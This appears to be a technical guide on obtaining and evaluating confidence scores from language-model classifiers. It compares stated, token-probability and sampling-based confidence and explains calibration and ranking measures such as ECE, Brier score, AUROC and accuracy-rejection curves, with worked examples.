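Either version can also check a label from another source, such as another program, but the scores may not separate good labels from bad ones. Kim and Kang gave models answers to trivia and exam questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. On average, the reference answer scored only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two scores were equal in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. Wording made a larger difference on one dataset, where a correct answer in its standard form scored 0.114 higher than an equally correct alternative form. Kim and Kang did not test P(True) itself, so its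 token probabilities may do better.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Instead of asking for a score, the user can run the same prompt several times and count how often the label comes back. For M replies,

confidence = (number of replies that give the chosen label) / M.

The model has to sample its replies at a temperature above 0, or they will barely vary. Merdjanovska et al. sampled four replies at temperature 1, which takes four times as much compute as generating a single label.

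Four replies give a very rough score. With two labels, the more common label's share of the replies can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the model would write "hateful" 80% of the time, all four replies will be "hateful" 41% of the time, giving a score of 1. The standard error of the "hateful" share is 0.2, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 64 replies.

If the reply is a one-token label sampled at temperature 1, the share of replies giving a label approaches that label's token probability as M grows. Sampling is then an inefficient way to estimate a number that the model has already computed. Sampling makes more sense when the service hides token probabilities, or when the model reasons before it answers. Once the reasoning has come out in favour of "hateful", the probability of writing "hateful" is close to 1, even though a second attempt might reach the other label.

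Results for Qwen3-32B fit this explanation. When the model used reasoning, the AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.622 for agreement and fell from 0.623 to 0.529 for token confidence.

Agreement can also be weighted by stated confidence. Xiong's team added up the stated confidence of the replies that gave the chosen label and divided it by the total for all replies. If two replies are "hateful" at 0.9 and 0.8 and a third is "not hateful" at 0.6, plain agreement is 2 / 3 = 0.67 and weighted agreement is 1.7 / 2.3 = 0.74.

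### Why stated scores bunch at round numbers

When Qwen3-32B rated its confidence on 872 film reviews, it used only eight different values, and more than half of its scores were 95. Newer and larger models do much the same. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on exam questions, mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of all scores. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions where it gave that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

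A model writes a confidence score the way it writes any other text, by choosing likely tokens. Xiong et al. (2023) found that most stated scores were multiples of five between 80 and 100, much like the percentages people use in conversation. At temperature 0, the usual setting for classification, the model always writes the most probable number. If that number is 95 for both an easy comment and a harder one, both get 95, even if 85 was nearly as probable for the harder one.

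Dai and Wang tested whether the bunching depended on the familiar scale by asking for scores on unfamiliar ones. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of scores were multiples of five, depending on the model, although only 15 of the 74 whole numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of scores fell clearly outside the range. On a scale from 60 to 100, scores still clustered near the top. Raising the temperature to 1 helped little, and 88% of GPT-5.2's scores on MMLU were still multiples of five. The preference for round numbers therefore persists when the scale changes, but these tests cannot show that it comes from the training text.

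Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. For every model they tried, scores on this scale separated right from wrong answers better than scores from 0 to 100. The gains were modest. On a measure that adjusts for task difficulty and has an ideal value of 1, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than either. On text classification, Merdjanovska's team tried a scale from 0 to 9 and found no real change in how well the scores ranked the labels, while the scores bunched together more. A shorter scale may make the scores slightly more informative, but models still use only a few distinct values.

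### Weighting the digits

Bunched scores give a moderator fewer review thresholds to choose from. Each distinct score is a possible threshold, so eight distinct scores allow only eight thresholds.

Merdjanovska's team propose reading the probabilities behind the number. When the model writes "95", it has also computed a probability for every other digit it could have written in each place. The weighted score is the average over these digits:

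score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

Weighting each digit by its probability can separate comments that receive the same written score. Suppose the model writes 95 for two comments. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The weighted score is 86 + 4 = 90. For the second, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, and the units digit probabilities are the same, so the weighted score is 89 + 4 = 93.

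The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit, and the service returns them only for the tens digit the model wrote. The error should be small, since the tens digit largely determines the result. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token, so models that treat "95" as a single token need a different version.

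The table gives results for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, averaged over four datasets: two of film reviews, one of question topics and one of product searches. Cost is the total number of input and output tokens, relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | Cost | AUROC | ECE | Share of scores in the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label token | yes | 1.0× | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0% |
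| Stated, 0–100 | no | 1.7× | 0.661 | 0.235 | 92% |
| Stated, two best labels | no | 2.3× | 0.689 | 0.202 | 93% |
| Agreement of four replies | no | 4.0× | 0.573 | 0.296 | 100% |
| Average of four stated scores | no | 6.8× | 0.678 | 0.238 | 45% |
| Stated, digits weighted | yes | 1.7× | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1% |

Weighting the digits almost eliminated the bunching without extra computation. On one set of film reviews, the number of distinct scores rose from 8 to 630. Ranking improved a little, both by AUROC and by a measure based on accuracy-rejection curves. Calibration was essentially unchanged, with the ECE going from 0.235 to 0.234. Scores drawn at random had an ECE of 0.223 in the same test, lower than all but one of the methods, so differences in ECE there are weak evidence of which method is useful.

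In practice, weighting the digits allows a finer choice of threshold. To reach 98% accuracy on those film reviews, a user would have to set aside 39.7% of them with the plain stated scores, against 28.1% with weighted digits. The gap looks wide because of the chosen target, since the plain scores reached 97.9% accuracy with only 23.6% of the reviews set aside.

Digit weighting requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that return only text. With those services, averaging several stated scores also reduces the bunching, but it costs about four times as much as getting a single score.

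### The same answer after different text

Kim and Kang held the answer fixed and changed only the text before it to measure how much that text affects the answer's token confidence.

The experiments used five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations. The main tests used short free-text answers instead of labels. The prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Each model therefore gave one answer and one stated confidence per question, and neither changed afterwards.

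The researchers then placed the same answer after three different texts and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time. In the first, bare version, the user's turn contained the question followed by "Answer:", and the assistant's turn began with the answer. In the second, "Answer:" was in the assistant's turn instead. In the third, the answer followed the original prompt and "Guess:", as it had when the model generated it.

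| Score for the same answers | Average score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence, "Answer:" in the assistant's turn | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Average token confidence rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the original prompt, though no answer changed. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, so the ranking of the answers by confidence changed too.

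The bare question and the original prompt gave almost the same ECE. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. The original prompt therefore usually gave the lower ECE when accuracy was above 50%, but never did when accuracy was below 50%.

These changes were large enough to reverse some comparisons with stated confidence. The better of the two methods by ECE switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% interval excluded a tie both before and after. The better method by AUROC also switched in 8.

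Most of the change came from the instructions. With "Answer:" kept at the start of the assistant's turn, adding a request to give only a short guess raised the average token confidence from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, even though the request does not mention confidence. After a bare question, an instruction-tuned model may tend to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when the model would have included that word later. The low score would then reflect the form of the reply as much as uncertainty about its content.

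The original prompt had another advantage, because the models had generated these answers from it by taking the most probable token at each step. Kim and Kang compared these answers with ones the same models gave to a different prompt. The two sets scored about the same when placed after the bare question, but when placed after the original prompt, the answers generated from it scored 0.187 higher.

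The effect was at least as large in four bigger models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models.

Choosing from fixed labels is closer to taking a multiple-choice test than to answering in free text, and the prompt usually had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kang repeated the comparison on two of the datasets with lettered options, where even the barest prompt asked for only a letter. Changing the prompt altered the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.057 or less for four of the models, but by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other for Qwen3.5-9B. The method with the better AUROC stayed the same whichever prompt was used. Asking for only the label thus seems to remove most of the problem for most models, though not for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the newest models tested.

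Kim and Kang conclude that there is no neutral text for measuring token confidence. For a classifier, it is sensible to measure confidence on the prompt that produces the labels. If someone rewrites that prompt, the old scores don't describe the new classifier, even if every label stays the same.

### Stated and token confidence on single items

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence is a readout of its token probabilities, in which case it would not matter much which one a user had. They studied 30 base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, including grammar, paraphrase and general knowledge, with up to 200 items per task. For each item, they compared the probability of the chosen option, renormalised over the allowed options, with a confidence score from 0 to 10 that the model wrote out.

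The average correlation between the two scores across single items was 0.135. A linear relationship that weak would account for about 2% of the variation in either score. The correlation was 0.48 when the researchers first averaged each score over a whole task for each model and prompt. Averaging can therefore make the two scores appear to agree even when one poorly predicts the other on individual comments.

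The correlation is low partly because the stated scores bunch together. If nearly every score is 9 or 10, there is little variation to correlate with token confidence. Instruction-tuned models also tend to put almost all the probability on one option, so token confidence varies little too. In the study's regression analysis, a wider spread of stated scores went with a higher correlation, but also with larger gaps between stated and token confidence.

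Prompts could change the stated scores without bringing them closer to the token probabilities. Zhang's team added praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks before the task in prompts to three models. All three additions raised average stated confidence, and praise raised it from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10. The correlation with token confidence fell each time, dropping from 0.27 to 0.13 with praise. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no significant difference.

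Because the two scores are only weakly correlated, testing one on labelled comments reveals little about the other. The correlation does not show which score better predicts whether a label is correct, and either could predict it poorly. The study covers only open models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, so the figure may not hold for current commercial models.

### The 2023 case for stated confidence

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models trained with human feedback was generally better calibrated than their conditional probabilities. They could not see token probabilities, so they estimated the conditional probabilities by counting how often an answer appeared in ten samples. Their result therefore compares stated confidence with agreement among samples, though many people took it as a reason to prefer stated confidence to token confidence. The models they tested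 are now several generations old.

Recent studies comparing stated confidence with actual token probabilities differ on which is better calibrated. In Kim and Kang's free-text tests, stated confidence had a higher average ECE than token probabilities (0.433 against about 0.30), whichever text preceded the answer. In Merdjanovska's classification tests, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.235 against 0.283) and ranked the labels better. For the instruction-tuned models in the 30-model study, the average ECE was about 0.29 for both.

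The 2023 result therefore does not support preferring stated confidence in general. A site with access to both scores can compare them on a few hundred of its own labelled comments, using the exact prompt it plans to run.

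## Scoring the confidence: calibration error, ranking and their traps

Once each predicted label has a confidence score and a reference label, testing the scores takes only arithmetic. But the choice of measure can change which of two classifiers looks better, and small details of the calculation can change the result.

One small example illustrates most of the measures. Suppose a model labels ten comments. It gives five labels a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of them are right.

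| | Labels | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Scored 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

### Calibration error and the reliability diagram

To compute the expected calibration error, sort the N labels into bins of similar confidence. For each bin b, take the number of labels n_b, their accuracy acc_b and their average confidence conf_b. Then

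ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|, summed over the bins.

With one bin for each score, the example gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Some papers, including *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), instead use a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. This gives 0.158 here.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The example's two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), both lie below the diagonal, where confidence exceeds accuracy. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of labels at each point.

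Unlike the diagram, ECE does not show whether the scores are too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. In the example this is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, the same as the ECE, because both groups are overconfident. If all five labels scored 0.9 had been right, that group would be underconfident by 0.10. The ECE would still be 0.15, but average confidence minus accuracy would be only 0.05, because one group's underconfidence would partly cancel the other's overconfidence. This can happen in practice, since the models in that paper tended towards overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

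### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. With c_i for the confidence in label i, and y_i equal to 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)².

In the example, this is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225, where lower is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. If a label has a 0.8 chance of being right, reporting a confidence of 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.20.

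When the labels fall into groups with identical scores, the Brier score splits into three parts:

- the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.025 in the example;
- minus the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, 0.040;
- plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy), 0.240.

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second measures how well the scores separate good labels from bad ones. Correcting the two scores to 0.8 and 0.4 would reduce the first part to zero and lower the Brier score to 0.200. Giving every label a score of 0.6 would produce a Brier score of 0.240, so the original scores are only slightly better than a constant.

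The third part depends only on accuracy, which makes the Brier score a poor way to compare the confidence of models that differ in accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Llama 3 had its worst ECE of any tested language in Chinese, at 0.419, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, at 0.196. Its accuracy in Chinese had collapsed. A model that is always wrong at a confidence of 0.42 has a Brier score of 0.18, which is lower than the 0.25 of a model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5. The paper advises against interpreting calibration measures when accuracy is at or below chance.

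### AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve

AUROC compares every right label with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right label scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right label scores higher in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong label scores higher in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.708. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

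An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of whether models can tell an author's age, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated positively but weakly with correctness (0.119).

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes when a site withholds its least confident labels. For each threshold t, the site rejects the labels with confidence below t. The horizontal axis gives the share of labels rejected, and the vertical axis gives the accuracy of the rest. In the example, the curve starts at (0, 0.60) and moves to (0.5, 0.80) when the site rejects the five labels with confidence 0.6. By convention, every curve ends at (1, 1).

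*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well one can predict a model's errors, reads such curves at a fixed error tolerance. In the example, a site could accept half of the labels if it tolerates 20% errors, but none if it tolerates only 10%. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarises all thresholds in one number, which rises with both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

### Measuring overconfidence and underconfidence separately

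Sakai, in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2024), proposed one measure for wrong answers, one for right answers, and a combination of the two:

- RO = 1 − average confidence on wrong labels
- RU = average confidence on right labels
- HMR = 2 × RO × RU / (RO + RU)

Higher is better for all three. The wrong labels in the example have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.675, so RO is 0.325. The right labels average 0.80, so RU is 0.80. HMR, the harmonic mean of RO and RU, is 0.462. HMR is low when either RO or RU is low. For example, an RO of 0.9 and an RU of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but an HMR of 0.18.

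Sakai objects to ECE because it can improve when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. In one example, a bin holds three answers, each with a confidence of 0.4, and two are right. The bin is underconfident on average, so raising the wrong answer's score to 0.6 brings average confidence closer to accuracy. ECE improves from 0.178 to 0.156, while HMR worsens from 0.557 to 0.489. The Brier score of the chosen answers also worsens, because each answer's penalty depends only on its own score. Sakai's objection to the Brier score applies to the version that sums penalties over all the options.

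HMR does not reward calibration. The constant classifier described earlier, which is perfectly calibrated at 0.80, has an RO of 0.20, an RU of 0.80 and an HMR of 0.32. If it reported 0.50 every time, its HMR would rise to 0.50, even though it would be badly underconfident. Lowering every score can thus raise HMR without making the scores more informative. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses HMR to compare persona prompts, so its RO and RU figures matter as much as the combined one.

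Another option is to keep the bins but count only those where confidence exceeds accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports this overconfidence error alongside ECE. In one test, a model had an ECE of 0.141 but an overconfidence error of only 0.008, so nearly all its miscalibration was underconfidence.

### How the choice of bins changes ECE

With a single bin, ECE is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, so overconfident and underconfident groups can cancel out. Too many bins can make ECE too high. If the ten scores in the example differed slightly and each label had its own bin, ECE would rise to about 0.39, because each bin's accuracy would be either 0% or 100% and couldn't match a confidence of 90%.

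Equal-width bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1, often leave most of the range empty because models rarely report low confidence. Many researchers therefore use bins with equal numbers of labels. Rules for choosing the number of bins vary. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a formula based on the logarithm of the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 items. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that binning biases the estimate unless the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample, and cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

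The choice of bins matters most when scores bunch at a few values. For the same GPT-5.2 answers to exam questions, Dai and Wang computed an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins with equal counts. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the three figures were 0.115, 0.145 and 0.078. Equal-count bins don't fully solve the problem, since they can put labels with identical scores into different bins. When a model uses only twenty or so values, it is simpler to group labels by their exact score, as in the ten-label example, and merge the rare values.

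Comparisons of calibration error made with a single binning rule are more reliable than the absolute figures. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the calibration error of the moderation classifier Laya under five rules. The error of its original scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but both corrections tested lowered it under every rule. Dai and Wang's ranking of confidence scales also stayed the same with 10, 15 and 20 bins. If one paper reports an ECE of 0.08 and another reports 0.10 using different bins, those figures do not show which model is better calibrated.

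### Small samples

ECE is usually too high on small samples, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns 200 labels, all with scores close to 0.8, and a researcher divides them into ten bins of 20. By chance, the accuracy in a bin will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.07, so the ECE will be about 0.07 instead of 0. With 10,000 labels in ten bins of 1,000, it will be about 0.01.

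A single label can also change some measures a lot. If the wrong label with a confidence of 0.9 in the ten-label example had been right, the AUROC would be 0.857 instead of 0.708 and the Brier score 0.145 instead of 0.225. The ECE would not change, because an overconfidence of 0.10 would become an underconfidence of 0.10.

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular items in the test. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times (10,000 in Dai and Wang). The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two methods tested on the same items, the researcher should use the same resampled items for both and compute the interval for the difference between their scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested differences in ECE this way. Resampling does not remove the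 upward bias of ECE, so an ECE interval that excludes zero is not by itself evidence of miscalibration.

### Rare classes

When one class is rare, the overall ECE can be low even if the model's confidence in that class is poorly calibrated. Suppose a classifier labels 9,700 comments "not hateful" with a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 99% of them. It labels another 300 "hateful" with a confidence of 0.90 and is right on half of them. The overall ECE is only 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012, although confidence in the "hateful" labels is 0.40 too high.

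AUROC is misleading here too. It is 0.80 overall because the "not hateful" labels have higher confidence scores and are more often right. But every "hateful" label has the same score, so moderators can't use the scores to choose which of those 300 to check.

The remedy is to calculate the measures separately for each predicted label. A random sample of 500 comments would contain only about 15 that this classifier labels "hateful", so the test set should include extra comments with that label. In any overall figure, comments with that label then have to be weighted down to their normal share.

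### Scoring the chosen label or every label

When a model gives a probability to each of four labels for each item, some researchers test only the probability of the chosen label, while others test all four, counting each label as right or wrong. Suppose a model always gives 0.70 to its chosen label and 0.10 to each of the others, and is right 70% of the time.

| | Chosen label only | All four labels |
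|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.48 if summed over labels, 0.12 if averaged |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The AUROC over all four labels is high because the model can usually distinguish the correct label from the other options. The AUROC over only the chosen labels is at chance level because the scores don't separate the model's wrong answers from its correct ones. A moderator deciding which labels to check needs the AUROC for the chosen labels, and comparing it with one for all labels is meaningless.

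Another problem is that separately requested scores need not add up to 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of four answer options, the average total ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on the method and how the answers were presented. Only one option was right for each question, so the scores were too high on average, regardless of the models' accuracy.

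### A low ECE from a nearly constant score

Scores that barely vary, like those of the constant classifier, can have a low ECE and still be useless for ranking. On the author-age test, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88.0 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Its ECE would have been low if its accuracy had happened to be 88%, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* concludes that such scores carry almost no information about individual answers.

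*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of obtaining confidence from eleven models. On a set of science questions, a score computed from the models' attention patterns had the lowest average ECE, 0.02, but its AUROC was only 0.55. The method with the best AUROC, 0.75, had a much worse ECE of 0.15. A reliability diagram that also shows the number of labels at each point would reveal the problem, because nearly all the labels would be at one point.

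### Joining the points of an accuracy-rejection curve

Bunched scores also distort the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve has real points only at thresholds that separate two scores, and the area depends on how the researcher joins those points. In the ten-label example, the points are (0, 0.60), (0.5, 0.80) and (1, 1). Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy at its previous value until the next threshold, which gives an area of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70. Linear interpolation gives 0.80.

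The straight lines imply that rejecting a quarter of the labels would raise accuracy to 0.70, but no threshold rejects exactly a quarter. A constant score has only the points (0, 0.60) and (1, 1), and the line between them also has an area of 0.80. Linear interpolation therefore gives useless scores the same area as informative ones. Stepwise interpolation gives the constant score an area of 0.60.

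Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice changed the ranking of the methods they tested. The table shows the areas for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of four replies | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated, two best labels | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
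| Average of four stated scores | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Label token | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement among four replies fell from first to last. It probably dropped the most because all four replies often agree, which gives a large share of the labels the top score. The last real point of the curve is then far to the left, and the long straight line from there to (1, 1) adds a lot of area. The area for token probabilities didn't change, because they take so many different values that the points are close together. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement fell from first to last of the four methods available.

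Merdjanovska and colleagues traced the linear version to scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. It has dedicated functions for AUROC but none for AUARC, so researchers use a general function that joins points with straight lines. Some papers also define AUARC with the linear rule, including *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024). Published AUARC values for stated confidence or repeated sampling may therefore be too high.

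Stepwise interpolation slightly understates the area, because a site could also reject a random part of a tied group. On a large dataset with the same proportions as the ten-label example, that would give an area of about 0.74, still well below the linear figure.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

None of the measures so far test how a score responds to changes in language. Xia and colleagues argue that confidence should stay put when only the wording changes, and move when the answer's meaning changes. They propose three tests, which need no reference labels:

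- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the prompt changes but the answer means the same.
- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across differently worded answers with the same meaning, all from one prompt.
- Sensitivity compares two groups of answers to the same question, the most common meaning and the least common one. It is the average difference in confidence between the groups, minus the average difference within the more common group, ignoring the sign of the result.

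A simulation shows how existing measures might miss these problems. It used a score that depended on how hard each question was but ignored the answer. The score looked good on both ECE (0.01) and AUROC (0.83). Its stability was perfect, but its sensitivity was 0.

They then tested real models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. They used ten versions of each prompt to test robustness and sampled ten answers per question for the other two tests. GPT-4o judged which answers had the same meaning. The table shows averages across the models for six of the ten methods on the science questions. A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from a model's internal activations.

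| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the end of the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
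| Attention patterns | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Most methods were robust and stable but not very sensitive. The more sensitive ones used the generated answer directly. A probe given only the question can't do this, so its score doesn't change with the answer.

Robustness was high partly because the rewordings were mild. One changed "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", for example, and all of them told the model to give only the answer. Kim and Kang's larger prompt changes had moved token confidence far more. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence itself, by changing the scale or asking for a phrase instead of a number, the robustness of stated confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.913, which means the typical spread of scores for one answer grew from about 0.01 to 0.09.

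Confidence can score high on sensitivity and still move in the wrong direction. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Convex", "Concave lens" and "Concave" in different samples. Its stated confidence was 1.00 for "Convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 for both versions of the right answer, yet it received perfect scores for stability and sensitivity. Evaluations should therefore report AUROC alongside sensitivity.

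Xia and colleagues did not test classification or multiple-choice questions. With two labels and renormalised token probabilities, a confidence of 0.8 in "hateful" means 0.2 in "not hateful", so some sensitivity to the label is built in. Stated confidence may lack this sensitivity, which a site can check by proposing each label in turn for the same comment and asking the model how likely that label is to be right.

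### Which measure answers which question

| Practical question | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| Does a score of 0.9 mean that 90% of such labels are right? | Reliability diagram and ECE, for each predicted label |
| Is the model too sure or not sure enough? | Average confidence minus accuracy |
| How confident is it in its wrong labels, and in its right ones? | RO and RU |
| Which labels should moderators check first? | AUROC of the chosen labels, for each predicted label |
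| How many labels can the site accept at a given error rate? | Accuracy-rejection curve, read at that error rate |
| Which of two sets of scores for the same labels is better overall? | Brier score |
| Will the scores survive a small edit to the prompt? | Robustness |
| Does the score depend on the answer, or only on the question? | Sensitivity, together with AUROC |

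## How instruction tuning and the chat format change confidence

The reports from 2022 and 2023 suggested that instruction tuning makes a model's confidence less trustworthy, but they did not separate the effect of the training from that of the chat template. Later experiments did, and some studies have found tuned models that are better calibrated than their base models.

### Six models before and after tuning

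Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied six open models that each have a base and an instruction-tuned version. They measured token confidence on MMLU questions for the base model, the tuned model without the chat template, and the tuned model with it.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
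| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Calibration got worse at both steps in all six models. Tuning raised ECE by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B but by 32 in Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase from tuning would be about 9 points.

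The template mattered most for Llama 3.1 8B, where it added almost as much error as the tuning had. For Qwen3 4B it made almost no difference. The template's effect also depends on the scoring method. With P(True), which asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct, adding the template lowered the ECE of three tuned models and raised that of the other three.

### An answer shown as the model's own

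In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed each of the four options in the conversation as a proposed answer. In one version, the answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and the user then asked about "your answer". In the other, the user gave both the question and the answer, and asked about "the answer". The researchers measured confidence as P(True), as a stated percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

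Models gave the same answer more confidence when it was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

Their proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence score, which requires no retraining. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

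| Model and position of the answer | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, no template | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer closed about half of the gap between tuned and base models for P(True) and most of it for percentages. With phrases, the tuned models ended up better calibrated than the base models.

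The gain may be smaller for a working classifier. Three of every four answers in this test were wrong by design, so lowering every confidence score reduces the error. A discussion site would need confidence scores only for the labels its model had chosen, and most of those may be right. If 85% of the labels were right and the average stated confidence were 0.90, subtracting 0.18 from every score would change an overconfidence of 0.05 to an underconfidence of 0.13.

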